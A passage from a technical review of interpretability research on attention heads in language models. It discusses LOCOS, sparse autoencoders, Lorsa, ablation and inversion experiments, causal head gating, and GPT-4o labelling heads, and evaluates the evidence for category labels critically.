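LOCOS adds up φ over the hidden sentence and subtracts the average contribution of an equally long stretch of the other text:

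score = Σ φ(inside) − (n_in / n_out) · Σ φ(outside)

where n_in and n_out are the numbers of tokens inside and outside the sentence. The final score is the average over correct answer tokens. Subtracting the second term removes the effect of heads that promote the answer wherever they attend.

Gema and colleagues describe two hypothetical heads that attend to "Eiffel Tower" when the answer is "Yuki". One gives the words 30% of its attention but adds almost nothing to the logit for "Yuki". The other gives them 8% but adds 1.3 to that logit. The first head ranks higher by attention score and the second by LOCOS.

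The choices were tested by disabling the highest-ranked heads in Qwen3-8B and measuring ROUGE-L, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones. With no heads disabled, ROUGE-L on NoLiMa was 0.401.

| How the heads were chosen | 5 heads disabled | 50 heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Same comparison, attention weights only | – | 0.148 |
| Token matching on the literal task | 0.406 | 0.292 |
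| Token matching on NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Disabling random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. The second row shows that the OV circuit accounts for only part of the improvement. Even when the score uses attention alone, comparing the hidden sentence with the rest of the text lowers the result for 50 heads from 0.292 to 0.148. Also including what the heads write lowers it to zero.

The intervention replaces each selected head's query with a fixed average, so the head's attention no longer depends on the question. The OV circuit is unchanged, so the head still writes something. The experiment therefore shows that these heads' contribution depends on selective attention, even though LOCOS chose them partly for what they write.

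Disabling any heads that promote the answer might hurt performance. As a control, Gema and colleagues disabled the heads with the most negative scores, which promote the answer mainly from outside the hidden sentence, and performance stayed near normal. This control is imperfect because a few heads have very large positive scores, and the negative scores may not be as large. With the top LOCOS heads disabled, the model could still do arithmetic and recall facts from training, which is better evidence that these heads are specific to retrieval. But its accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which involves tracking objects through a long story.

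LOCOS also tends to select heads in different layers from token matching. Its ten highest-ranked heads in Qwen3-8B are in layers 29 to 34 of 36, while token matching also selects heads in early and middle layers in the two larger models that Gema and colleagues mapped in detail. Part of this difference could arise because LOCOS uses the direct path to the logits, which misses effects through later layers. Patching individual heads in Qwen3-8B also identified mostly late-layer heads, but only two of its top ten were on the LOCOS list. The results are stronger evidence for the LOCOS heads as a group than for any one of them.

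Including the OV circuit does not always improve the choice of heads, either. In Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B, LOCOS and the attention-only comparison performed about equally well. In Gemma-3-27B, disabling 20 heads chosen by attention alone reduced ROUGE-L to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for heads chosen by LOCOS. A tuned lens closed much of the gap when more heads were disabled, but it made the choice of the highest-ranked heads worse. In that model, where a head attends seems to contain information about its importance that these projections onto the answer do not capture.

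## Learned features inside a head's output

Singular value decomposition splits a GPT-2 head into at most 64 perpendicular directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, which can number more than 64 and need not be perpendicular. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on attention layers and used them to inspect every head in GPT-2 Small.

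### From a layer's output to features

Each of the 12 heads in a GPT-2 Small layer computes a vector of 64 numbers at every position, which W_O then expands to the width of the residual stream. Kissane and colleagues took the 12 vectors before that expansion, joined them end to end into one vector z of 768 numbers, and trained an SAE on each layer to reconstruct z:

f_i = max(0, w_i · z + c_i)

z ≈ Σ_i f_i d_i + b

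Here f_i is the strength of feature i and d_i is its direction. Training adjusts w_i, c_i, d_i and b to reduce the reconstruction error, while a penalty on the sum of the strengths keeps most of them at zero. On average, between 3 and 21 features were active per token, depending on the layer. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing learned features, lists 24,576 features in the layer 2 dictionary, or 32 for each dimension of z.

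To interpret a feature, researchers look at the passages where it is strongest and the tokens its direction promotes. Kissane and colleagues examined 30 random features per layer and could interpret 80% on average, ranging from 60% in layer 8 to 97% in three of the early layers. Replacing each layer's output with the dictionary's reconstruction preserved between 76% and 99% of the layer's benefit to the model's predictions, so the dictionaries miss part of some layers' output.

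The features belong to the whole layer, but each direction d_i consists of 12 slices, one per head. The length of a slice indicates how strongly that head writes the feature:

share of head k = |d_i,k| / Σ_j |d_i,j|

Suppose a layer has two heads with two dimensions each, and a feature has the direction (0.8, 0, 0.36, 0.48). The first head's slice has length 0.8 and the second's has length 0.6, so their shares are 57% and 43%. In GPT-2 Small, which has 12 heads per layer, an even split would give each head about 8%.

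These shares come from the weights alone. One can also split a feature's strength on a particular token by head, because w_i · z is a sum of one dot product per head. One can split each head's part further by source position, as in direct logit attribution. The two ways of ranking a head's features roughly agreed in the heads the researchers compared, though less well in a few, such as L8H5.

### A survey of every head in GPT-2 Small

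For each of the model's 144 heads, one researcher took the ten features with the highest shares and looked for a common pattern. These are some of the results:

| Head | What its top ten features do |
|---|---|
| L6H9 | all ten continue a sequence that appeared earlier |
| L8H1 | each copies a different preposition, such as "with" or "from" |
| L7H9 | eight relate to reasons and justifications, such as "because" |
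| L9H2 | several concern death, discrimination, feminism or safety |
| L10H2 | some copy digits and others complete web addresses |

In 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. Another eight heads had only one or two exceptions, and four had features in exactly two groups. Kissane and colleagues concluded that about 90% of the heads have at least two roles. If those eight heads also counted as single-role, the figure would be 85%.

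Most of the listed single-role candidates copy tokens or follow grammar. None of those is a topic head, such as one for sports or months. L10H6 has features for official titles, but it is not among the candidates.

The researchers tested L10H2 without using the SAE. They wrote one set of prompts in which the model has to repeat a digit and another in which it has to complete a web address, then removed each head in layer 10 in turn. Removing L10H2 reduced performance the most on both sets. This is good evidence that L10H2 has two roles, but it was the only head they tested for several roles in this way.

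Ten features are a small sample, and all ten could reflect a head's most prominent role even if it has others. Kissane and colleagues therefore treat ten related features as only weak evidence that a head has a single role, though they count unrelated features as evidence against it. They also warn that the judgements were subjective and that the features don't explain how the heads' attention patterns arise.

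Even when a head has one role, the survey's label can be too narrow, as it was for L1H5, one of the 14 candidates. Whether L5H10 has one role depends on how broadly a role is defined. All ten of its features promote words that suit the current context, but some of the contexts are unrelated. The researchers counted it as polysemantic, but accepted that "context head" might be a reasonable name for everything it does.

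The features can also distinguish heads that share a label. L5H1 and L5H5 are both induction heads, but the features suggested that L5H1 copies mainly when at least two tokens in a row match the earlier text. Kissane and colleagues tested this by taking passages with such a match and changing them so that only one token matched. L5H1's average attention to the token it should copy fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5's was still 0.43.

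### Unrelated features, possibly one role

Heads with several roles also occur in larger, more recent models than GPT-2 Small, which dates from 2019. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an early head in Claude Haiku 3.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, that has three unrelated behaviours. The head attends from the second part of a year to the first (from "776" to "1" in 1776), between the pieces of a long word, and from one line break to the previous one. Its queries, keys and outputs each formed three separate clusters, one for each behaviour.

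Another head in Haiku 3.5 makes the 90% estimate harder to interpret. Earlier research found that this head selects the answer to multiple-choice questions. On ordinary text, it also helps the model give sentiment labels and track speakers in a dialogue. Different features are active in each case, so a count like the GPT-2 survey's would probably give this head several roles. But its activations form one continuous cloud, and in the examples that Luger and colleagues examined, it always copies content from the position it attends to. Features that are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream also end up close together after multiplication by the head's key matrix.

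Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this head's only role is to copy whatever earlier layers have marked as relevant. They are not fully convinced, because they have examined only a handful of cases and have no description precise enough to test on the rest. If they are right, some GPT-2 heads that the survey counted as polysemantic may also have a single, more abstract role. The 90% figure is therefore better read as the share of heads for which one reader could not find a single description that covered the top ten features.

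### One role spread over several heads

Conversely, one role may need several heads. Researchers call it attention-head superposition when a model performs more roles than it has heads by using the heads in different combinations. Kissane and colleagues joined the heads' outputs before training the SAE, partly so that it could find features spread across several heads. Their survey would still miss many of these features because they looked for ones that depend mostly on one head.

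Chughtai and colleagues give a theoretical example with two heads and three possible answers, A, B and C. Head X is active in contexts A and B, where it writes A + 2B − 2C. Head Y is active in contexts A and C, where it writes A − 2B + 2C.

| Context | Active heads | Logit of A | Logit of B | Logit of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X and Y | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | X | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| C | Y | 1 | −2 | 2 |

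Two heads are enough to rank the correct answer first in all three contexts. But X's top token is always B and Y's is always C, even in context A, where the correct answer is A. Running more prompts would not reveal what X contributes in context A, because each head writes the same vector whenever it is active. Removing X there would change the top answer from A to C, which would show that X matters but not what it contributes.

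An SAE trained on X alone could not distinguish context A from context B either, but one trained on both heads could, because X and Y are active together only in context A. The penalty on feature strengths also favours a separate feature for that combination. If the two heads' outputs have equal length r, two features need a total strength of 2r to represent them, while a single feature for the pair needs √2 · r, or about 1.4r. Whether training finds this feature would depend partly on how common context A is.

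Chughtai and colleagues originally chose to study factual recall because they hoped to find a real example of this, which would require the question to control which heads are active. In Pythia-2.8b, however, most subject heads extract the same facts whatever the question, and the theoretical picture did not hold up in their data. As of May 2026, Luger and colleagues suspected that some roles are spread over several heads but knew of no confirmed example in a real language model.

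They also point out that a head can be polysemantic without superposition. An MLP neuron writes along only one direction, so if it has several meanings, other neurons are needed to determine which one applies. A head writes to many dimensions, so it can promote sports along one direction and months along another, and later layers can read the two separately. A list of categories could be complete for such a head, but for X and Y, even a full list of top tokens would leave out A.

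### Replacing heads with finer units

An SAE breaks up a layer's output but leaves the attention patterns that produced it unexplained. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replaced the whole attention layer with thousands of smaller units, a method they call Lorsa. Each unit reads one number from each source position and writes along one fixed direction d. At position t, it adds

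output(t) = z(t) · d, where z(t) = Σ_s A(t,s) · (x_s · w)

The vector w determines what the unit reads, and A(t,s) is its attention weight. At each position, only the units with the largest z(t) are active. Training makes their combined output match the original layer's.

| Model | Original heads per layer | Lorsa units per layer | Active units per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | about 6,000 | 64 |
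| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | about 32,000 | 128 |

Some of the units have narrower categories than any head described so far. In Pythia-160M, one responds to Apple and its products, another responds to years of birth and death, and a third promotes "Four" and "Five". In Llama-3.1-8B, some units attend to words about one topic, such as the presidency or alcohol addiction, from every later position in the text. He and colleagues hypothesise that these units keep the topic available and favour suitable vocabulary.

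Even when each unit has a clear label, it can take several units to identify an input. For the prompt "36+62=", three units in Llama-3.1-8B respond to the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions, so identifying the number requires all three units.

He and colleagues also calculated which original heads in Pythia-160M account for at least 90% of each unit. For about half the units, a single head was enough. About a quarter needed two heads, and the rest three or more. (The paper's main text says that about 25% of the units are spread over several heads, which does not fit this breakdown.)

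This is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks. For example, one unit copies "you" when "you" followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, and L5H0 and L5H7 contribute almost equally to it. Each is an induction head, so the two may perform the same function. Superposition of the kind in the X and Y example requires a role that can't be seen in either head separately.

The GPT-2 survey reported that about 90% of heads have several roles. He et al. cite it as reporting failed attempts to interpret more than 90% of heads, but finding two clear roles for a head is not a failure to interpret it.

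### Is the head an arbitrary container?

The main argument for treating the head as a unit is that everything it writes at a position shares one set of attention weights, so two features within a head cannot attend to different words, whatever their directions. Similarly, Lorsa's units share QK circuits, because giving each unit its own would take too many resources. In Pythia-160M, 64 units share each of the 96 QK circuits. He et al. found that reconstruction became much worse when there were fewer QK circuits than original heads.

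They also tried keeping these circuits fixed at the original heads' weights. The reconstruction then left 12.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11.3% when training started from random weights. They take the difference as a sign that Lorsa learns something the original circuits lack. The difference is also small, which suggests that the original heads' attention patterns are already fairly good units.

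Some heads do seem to have one main role. *Copy Suppression* explains 76.9% of the impact of L10H7 in GPT-2 Small with a single rule: when earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head suppresses it. The rule is precise but has no subject area, so a list of the words L10H7 suppresses would mostly reflect the texts a researcher happened to use.

The case against giving a whole head one label is strongest for what the head writes. The architecture doesn't require a head's 64 or 128 output dimensions to concern related subjects, and L10H2 writes about both digits and web addresses. Naming each feature separately avoids having to find one label for both.

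Which learned features appear also depends on the dictionary's size and training. Suppose a head promotes months and also does nine unrelated things. A small dictionary might have one feature for months, leaving nine places in the head's top ten features for its other roles. A larger dictionary might have a feature for each month, and these could fill the whole list. The head would then look polysemantic with the small dictionary and like a pure months head with the larger one. Repeating the GPT-2 survey with dictionaries of several sizes would show how many of its conclusions depend on dictionary size.

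Lorsa already shows signs of such splitting. It has separate units for copying "you", "ve", last names and abbreviations, and three units in one layer of Pythia-160M share the label "abbreviations in parentheses". Luger and colleagues argue that this happens because each unit is allowed only one output direction. A role such as copying or counting up needs many directions, so these methods divide it into many units when it may be better understood as one. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) also reports hidden polysemanticity and redundancy among the features, so they can be less pure than their labels suggest.

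He et al. also found that Lorsa and SAEs trained on the same layer make correlated errors, both in which tokens they reconstruct badly and in the direction of the error. Agreement between the two methods is therefore weaker support for a feature than agreement between independent methods. Most of the features or units learned by each method were inactive, even after the researchers searched for better training settings.

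*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a more recent approach called attention-sparse training, which fine-tunes a language model so that each head attends only to specific tokens. The fine-tuned model performs close to the original. This could make it easier to see where a head's output comes from, but the fine-tuning may also change what the head does, so a label found afterwards would need checking against the original model.

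## Tests that disable or reverse labelled heads

If certain heads specialise in countries, disabling them should make the model worse at questions about countries and affect its performance on other subjects much less. Disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers should do little harm to performance on either kind of question. Without these two comparisons, a drop in accuracy on country questions would be weak evidence of specialisation, because enough damage anywhere in a network lowers its accuracy.

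A labelled head may pass the comparison with random heads simply because removing a typical head does little harm. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) reviews research that removed many heads, sometimes most of them, from small or older transformers with little loss in performance. A harder comparison uses heads that matter to the task but have no special connection with the category.

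### Ways to disable a head

The simplest interventions multiply a head's output by a number α. An α of 0 removes the output, −1 reverses it, and a value above 1 strengthens it. Another intervention, mean replacement, swaps the head's output for its average over a set of prompts.

These can give different results for the same head. Take the invented heads B and C again, with prompts that are half about tennis players and half about footballers. Head B adds 2 to the logits of both sports every time, and head C adds 2 only to the correct one. On a prompt about a tennis player, they contribute these amounts:

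| Intervention | B: tennis | B: football | C: tennis | C: football |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Zeroing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean replacement | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign inversion | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

Mean replacement has no effect on head B, whose output always equals its average. It would therefore not detect a head that promotes a whole category on every prompt, unless the average came from a wider range of texts. Zeroing affects both heads, but it also removes any constant vector that later layers adapted to during training, so some of the damage may be unrelated to sport. Inversion changes the tennis logit twice as much as zeroing and makes head C favour the wrong sport. This makes it a sensitive test, but it exaggerates how much the model would lose without the head.

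All three interventions also change what later layers receive. To avoid this, researchers can cut only the direct path to the logits by removing the head's output from the final sum but leaving it in the input to every later layer.

### Reversing country heads in Mistral-7B

Basile and colleagues tested their SOMP rankings by inverting heads. They ranked Mistral-7B's heads for country names on TriviaQA's training questions, then measured performance on separate test questions, over 6% of which have a country as the answer. They scored answers with F1, which gives partial credit when an answer shares words with the correct one. For comparison, they inverted ten random sets of heads that SOMP had not selected, each with the same number of heads per layer as the SOMP selection.

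Inverting 8 heads, or 0.8% of the total, noticeably lowered the score on country questions. The score on other questions fell more gradually as the number of inverted heads rose. Inverting random sets of heads had no significant effect. Basile and colleagues expected some harm to the other questions, because their subject matter overlaps with countries.

They also inverted the heads that gave country words the highest average logit under the logit lens. This harmed performance on country questions and other questions equally. These heads provide the harder comparison because they matter for answering questions and also favour country words. The difference may arise because ranking by raw logits favours heads with large outputs of any kind, while the SOMP score measures the share of a head's output that country words explain.

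A second experiment tested whether inverting heads makes Mistral-7B's replies less toxic. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts (RTP), a set of text from the web, and Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET), a set of test cases written to provoke harmful replies. Another language model extracted toxic words from Mistral's replies, and SOMP used those words to select heads. The table shows the number of replies that a separate classifier judged toxic after inversion, divided by the number for the unmodified model.

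| Dataset | Heads inverted | SOMP | Logit lens | Random (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTP | 8 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 1.02 |
| RTP | 16 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| RTP | 32 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 1.13 |
| TET | 8 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| TET | 16 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| TET | 32 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.95 |

SOMP clearly outperforms the logit lens on TET with 32 heads, but most of the other differences are small. Basile and colleagues also counted toxic words that they had kept out of the head selection. Inverting 32 heads reduced these to 0.72 on RTP and 0.56 on TET, so the heads influence more than the words used to select them.

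"Toxicity heads" may still be the wrong name. The RTP prompts included an instruction not to say anything nice, so inverting a head that helps the model follow this instruction would also make the replies less toxic. Both measures count only toxicity, so a model that wrote nonsense could score well. The random sets make general damage a less likely explanation, but they don't rule it out for heads with larger outputs.

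### Image classes and captions

Basile and colleagues repeated the test on the vision-language model LLaVA-NeXT-7B. They used each dataset's class names to select heads and asked the model to choose one of those names. The table shows accuracy after inverting 32 heads, as a fraction of normal accuracy.

| Dataset | SOMP | Logit lens | Random (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
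| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.17 | 0.24 | 1.02 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.88 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| RESISC45 (aerial images) | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| DTD (textures) | 0.58 | 1.02 | 0.96 |

Inverting the heads selected for either digit dataset also reduced accuracy on traffic signs, many of which contain numbers. This supports labelling these heads as digit heads better than the MNIST result alone, because traffic signs look so different from MNIST images. However, an answer counted as correct only if it matched the class name exactly, so the heads might be needed to write a digit's name rather than to recognise the digit.

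The EuroSAT results are less specific to the selected heads, since intervening on random heads also reduced accuracy by about a quarter. The effect of random heads was larger in two models with fewer heads. Inverting 32 random heads reduced traffic-sign accuracy to 0.41 in Gemma3-12B and 0.38 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which makes the selected heads' effect hard to interpret. Inverting fewer heads was more informative. With 8 inverted in Gemma3-12B, MNIST accuracy fell to 0.25 for the selected heads and stayed at 1.00 for random ones.

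Captioning is a less demanding test, because a model can write a good caption without using any words from the category. Basile and colleagues inverted or strengthened LLaVA's heads for colours, sentiments and quantity while it described photographs. They counted the category's words in the captions and measured how well the captions agreed with human ones, again relative to the unmodified model.

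| Category | Words, 16 heads inverted | Quality | Words, 32 heads at five times strength | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 0.18 | 0.91 | 2.44 | 0.89 |
| Sentiments | 0.10 | 0.98 | 4.57 | 0.88 |
| Quantity | 0.10 | 0.83 | 1.61 | 0.90 |

The results for colours and sentiments are some of the best evidence for category labels. Inverting the labelled heads greatly reduced the number of colour or sentiment words in the captions, strengthening the heads greatly increased it, and the captions remained mostly sound. In one example, inverting the colour heads removed only the word "pink" from a description of a dachshund in a pink sweater. Inverting random heads didn't reduce the number of category words, and strengthening them had little effect.

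The quantity heads may affect grammatical number as well as number words. Inverting them changed "Two women walking dogs on leashes" to "Woman walking dog on leash", making "dogs" singular even though the original caption didn't say how many dogs there were. One caption is weak evidence for this, though. Strengthening the heads changed the two women to three people, so a caption with more number words doesn't necessarily give more accurate counts.

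### Removing relation heads from Pythia-12B

Elhelo and Geva used zeroing to test the relations that MAPS had found in the weights. For each relation, they wrote a prompt such as "The capital of France is" and removed the highest-scoring heads, up to 150 of Pythia-12B's 1,440, stopping early if accuracy reached zero. They compared this with removing equal numbers of random heads and with the effect on up to five control tasks that require other relations. These are some of the accuracies:

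| Relation | Before | Random heads removed | Relation heads removed | Control tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.00 | from 0.89 to 0.90 |
| Year to following year | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.00 | from 0.83 to 0.79 |
| Country to language | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.89 both times |
| Name copying | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 | from 0.90 to 0.92 |
| Word to first letter | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.34 | from 0.91 to 0.74 |
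| Adjective to comparative | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.20 | from 0.92 to 0.63 |

When the heads for capitals were removed, the model completely lost the ability to name capitals, but its performance on the control tasks didn't fall at all. Removing the heads that turn adjectives into comparatives, such as "fast" into "faster", also harmed unrelated tasks, though less than the target task, so these heads evidently do other things as well. In the Llama-3.1 models, performance on the target task often fell less, but in 9 of 11 relations it still fell more than performance on the control tasks, and more than it did when random heads were removed.

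The choice of control tasks makes the test easier to pass. Elhelo and Geva used a relation as a control only if fewer than 15% of the removed heads also counted as heads for that relation. This is reasonable for checking whether the model still works in general, but it excludes the tasks most likely to depend on the same heads, so the control score of 0.90 doesn't rule out that the capital heads help with, say, naming a country's largest city.

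A fall in performance on the labelled category but not on the controls is good evidence for the label, because heads chosen for the wrong reason would rarely cause one. But a head may also have other roles, which the controls detect only if their tasks require them. For example, L10H2 in GPT-2 Small helps with both repeated digits and web addresses. If Kissane and colleagues had tested it only on digits, with questions about capitals as controls, they could easily have mistaken it for a pure digits head.

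These experiments also remove heads in groups. If 30 heads together are necessary for naming capitals, some of them may contribute little, and others may only pass on that the answer is a place. The fall in accuracy is stronger evidence for the ranking as a whole than for the label on any single head.

### Self-repair and the direct path

The opposite error is to reject a correct label because removing the head has little effect. Later components may compensate for the missing output, which researchers call self-repair or the hydra effect. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the logit of "tennis" and a later head normally adds 0.5. If the later head adds 1.8 when the first is removed, the total falls from 2.5 to 1.8, a drop of only 0.7 rather than 2.0.

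Chughtai and colleagues therefore cut only the direct path to the logits in Pythia-2.8b. In the example, the later head would still receive the first head's output and keep adding 0.5, so the total would fall by the full 2.0. They cut this path for all the heads of one type at a time, or for the MLP layers, and measured how much the loss rose. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer.

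| Relation | Normal loss | Without subject heads | Without relation heads | Without mixed heads | Without MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays the sport of | 0.68 | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| is in the country of | 0.51 | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| plays in the league called | 1.58 | +170% | +97% | +186% | +105% |
| has the primary macronutrient of | 1.60 | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

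A loss of 0.68 corresponds to a typical probability of about 51% for the correct sport. This would fall to about 45% without the direct contribution of the subject heads, and to about 9% without the direct contribution of the relation heads. Most of the strongest heads for this relation are mixed, so they also take information from the athlete's name. This helps explain why the model can do so well without the subject heads, which extract an athlete's sport.

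The percentages are harder to compare between rows because the normal losses differ. For example, removing the subject heads raises the loss by 2.7 for leagues, while removing the relation heads raises it by 1.7 for sports, yet the percentage for leagues is smaller.

This experiment tests where a head gets its information, not which subject it specialises in. It doesn't show, for example, whether removing the sports heads would make answers about countries worse. Cutting the direct path also misses any contribution a head makes through later heads, so it would understate the importance of heads that mainly signal the task, such as those Yang and colleagues found in Llama.

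Chughtai and colleagues also used patching to check whether relation heads pass on facts about the subject. They replaced the outputs of the five strongest relation heads with those heads' outputs for a different subject. On sports prompts, this made the model no worse on average. On country prompts, the correct answer didn't become less probable either, but its lead over the other subject's country shrank slightly. These heads therefore behave much more like head B than head C.

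### Labelling a head by the loss it prevents

Researchers can also use ablation to choose a head's label. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) did this in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* for a small transformer with two attention layers, 16 heads and no MLPs. They replaced each head's output with its average, ran the model on 100,000 samples of its training text, and collected the 1,000 positions where the loss rose most. They then used a program to check what those positions had in common.

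Most of the labels describe patterns of text rather than subjects. (The head numbers here are unrelated to those in GPT-2.) L1H5 closes brackets and quotation marks at 98% of its 1,000 positions. L1H0 helps with numbers, prices and phrases such as "years ago". L1H4 comes closest to a subject category, because it helps predict "Associated Press", "spokeswoman" and other words common in news articles. But it also completes phrases such as "prevent … from", so the label "news head" would be too narrow.

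This method doesn't depend on the logit lens, and it includes a head's effects through later layers. It finds the words whose prediction depends on the head, which may differ from the words the head promotes most. If three heads all promote months, removing any one of them might barely raise the loss on "October", and then none would get a months label. As with rankings by maximum score, the 1,000 worst positions may not represent the head's ordinary behaviour.

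The program compared each position with a fixed list of patterns, in order, and stopped at the first match. Wang and colleagues point out that positions without a match might follow a pattern missing from the list, so they also inspected examples by hand. For L0H7, only 23% of positions matched the bracket pattern that gave the head its label, but many of the others involved similar patterns that the program had missed.

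The same procedure showed that roles can move between heads during training. After 8,500 steps, L0H0 was responsible for predicting "ago" in phrases such as "one year ago". By the end of training, at 50,000 steps, L1H0 had taken over this role, and L0H0 predicted "ago" only as the end of words such as "Santiago". A label from one saved version of a model may therefore be wrong for a later one.

### Learning which heads to keep

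Removing heads one at a time can miss a role that several heads share. Causal head gating instead adjusts all the heads together, multiplying each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1. It trains the gates to maximise the probability of the correct text for a task, while keeping the model's weights fixed.

A gate near 1 could mean that the head helps or merely that it does no harm. Nam and colleagues therefore train the gates twice from the same starting point, once with a slight pressure towards 1 and once with a slight pressure towards 0. If the results are G⁺ and G⁻, the scores for each head are

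facilitating = G⁻

interfering = 1 − G⁺

irrelevant = G⁺ × (1 − G⁻)

Here are three invented heads:

| G⁺ | G⁻ | Facilitating | Interfering | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.92 |

The first head's gate stays open even when pushed to close, so the task depends on that head. The second head's gate closes even when pushed to stay open, which suggests that the head makes the task harder. The third head's gate opens or closes depending on which way it is pushed.

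Nam and colleagues applied this method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. About 63% of heads were irrelevant to syntax tasks and 65% to commonsense questions, compared with 39% for mathematics. These tasks are much broader than a category such as sports or months. But the method needs only examples of text to predict, so researchers could run it on a set of questions about one subject.

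The fitting was repeated ten times for each model and task, with different random seeds. The table shows the share of Llama-3.1-8B heads with a facilitating score of at least 0.5.

| Task | In all ten runs | In at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4% | 68.5% |
| Common sense | 18.7% | 60.3% |
| Mathematics | 25.3% | 75.0% |

The model was the same in every run, so the differences come from which other heads the gates happened to keep. Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task, and that a head's role depends on the other heads. A head could therefore promote country names reliably but be necessary only when certain other heads are missing. Removing it alone might have no effect, even though its output supports the label.

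## How people and language models name the category

Most of the methods described so far end with a list of tokens, and someone then has to decide what the tokens have in common. A reader may see a pattern where there is none, or describe a real one too broadly or too narrowly. In the Pythia-2.8b study, the researchers wrote their labels by hand, which is practical for nine heads but slow for a thousand. Elhelo and Geva had GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, write them.

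### GPT-4o as a reader of token lists

Elhelo and Geva gave GPT-4o the MAPS list for each of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-6.9B, with 30 salient tokens per head and five promoted tokens per salient token. They asked for one sentence about the input tokens and one about the pattern linking them to the outputs, or just "Unclear". GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the heads. The rate was between 60% and 96% in the middle and upper layers, and between 20% and 60% in the early and last layers.

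GPT-4o sometimes explained at length that it saw no pattern. Elhelo and Geva therefore counted every response containing the string "clear" as a negative, and they regard the resulting number of heads without a pattern as an upper limit. (A description that mentioned nuclear power would also have counted as a negative.)

They then examined 107 of the heads with a described pattern. They classed 38% of the operations as semantic (such as going from "month" to "year"), 36% as algorithmic (such as capitalising a word) and 26% as linguistic (such as completing a word fragment). If these heads are typical, GPT-4o found a semantic operation in about 24% of all heads in the two models. Heads with a subject category, such as sports or months, would be only part of that 24%.

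The classes can be hard to separate. L16H1 in Pythia-6.9B maps "inhib" to "inhibition" and "resil" to "resilience", which Elhelo and Geva give as examples of a linguistic operation. But it also maps "prophyl" to "protection" and "salvage" to "saving", pairs linked by meaning. GPT-4o's description of the head mentions truncated words, contexts of protection and resistance, and expansion into related words. The names "word-completion head" and "protection head" would each fit part of that description.

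### What the human raters judged

Five graduate students checked GPT-4o's responses for a random sample of 138 heads in Pythia-6.9B and 134 in GPT-2 XL. For each head, they saw GPT-4o's response and the same 30 mappings it had seen, and first looked for a pattern themselves. A pattern counted only if it appeared in at least 20 mappings and either the rule linking inputs to outputs was clear or the output tokens were closely related. A theme found only in the input tokens did not count.

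GPT-4o was right about whether there was a pattern in 80% of cases. In 87% of its errors, it described a pattern that the rater could not see. It also described a pattern for 95% of the heads where the rater did see one. Together, these rounded percentages imply approximately the following numbers of heads:

| | GPT-4o described a pattern | GPT-4o found none |
|---|---|---|
| Rater saw a pattern | 133 | 7 |
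| Rater saw none | 47 | 85 |

GPT-4o rarely misses a pattern, but it described one for more than a third of the heads where the rater saw none. These heads accounted for about a quarter of its descriptions (47 of 180). If the same fraction held for its descriptions across all 2,224 heads, a person could confirm a pattern in about 46% of the heads, not 62%.

The raters called fewer than 2% of the descriptions "poor", which meant that the description did not capture the pattern at all. The other descriptions were not necessarily accurate, because the raters had separate options for those that were too general, too specific or partly wrong. For example, "sports" would be too general rather than poor as a description of a head that promotes only racket sports.

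Seeing GPT-4o's response may also have led the raters to find the pattern it described. Asking them to write their own descriptions first would have reduced this risk.

The study tests whether a description fits a list of 30 tokens, but the list is less than 0.1% of either model's vocabulary and may not represent the head. Elhelo and Geva found that saliency is less concentrated on a few tokens after the early layers, so the 30 most salient tokens may leave out much of what a head in a later layer does.

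### Scoring a name

A stricter test is to check the name against tokens that the reader did not see when choosing it. For example, a researcher could hide half of a head's top tokens, name the category from the other half, and ask a second person or model to predict the hidden tokens from the name alone.

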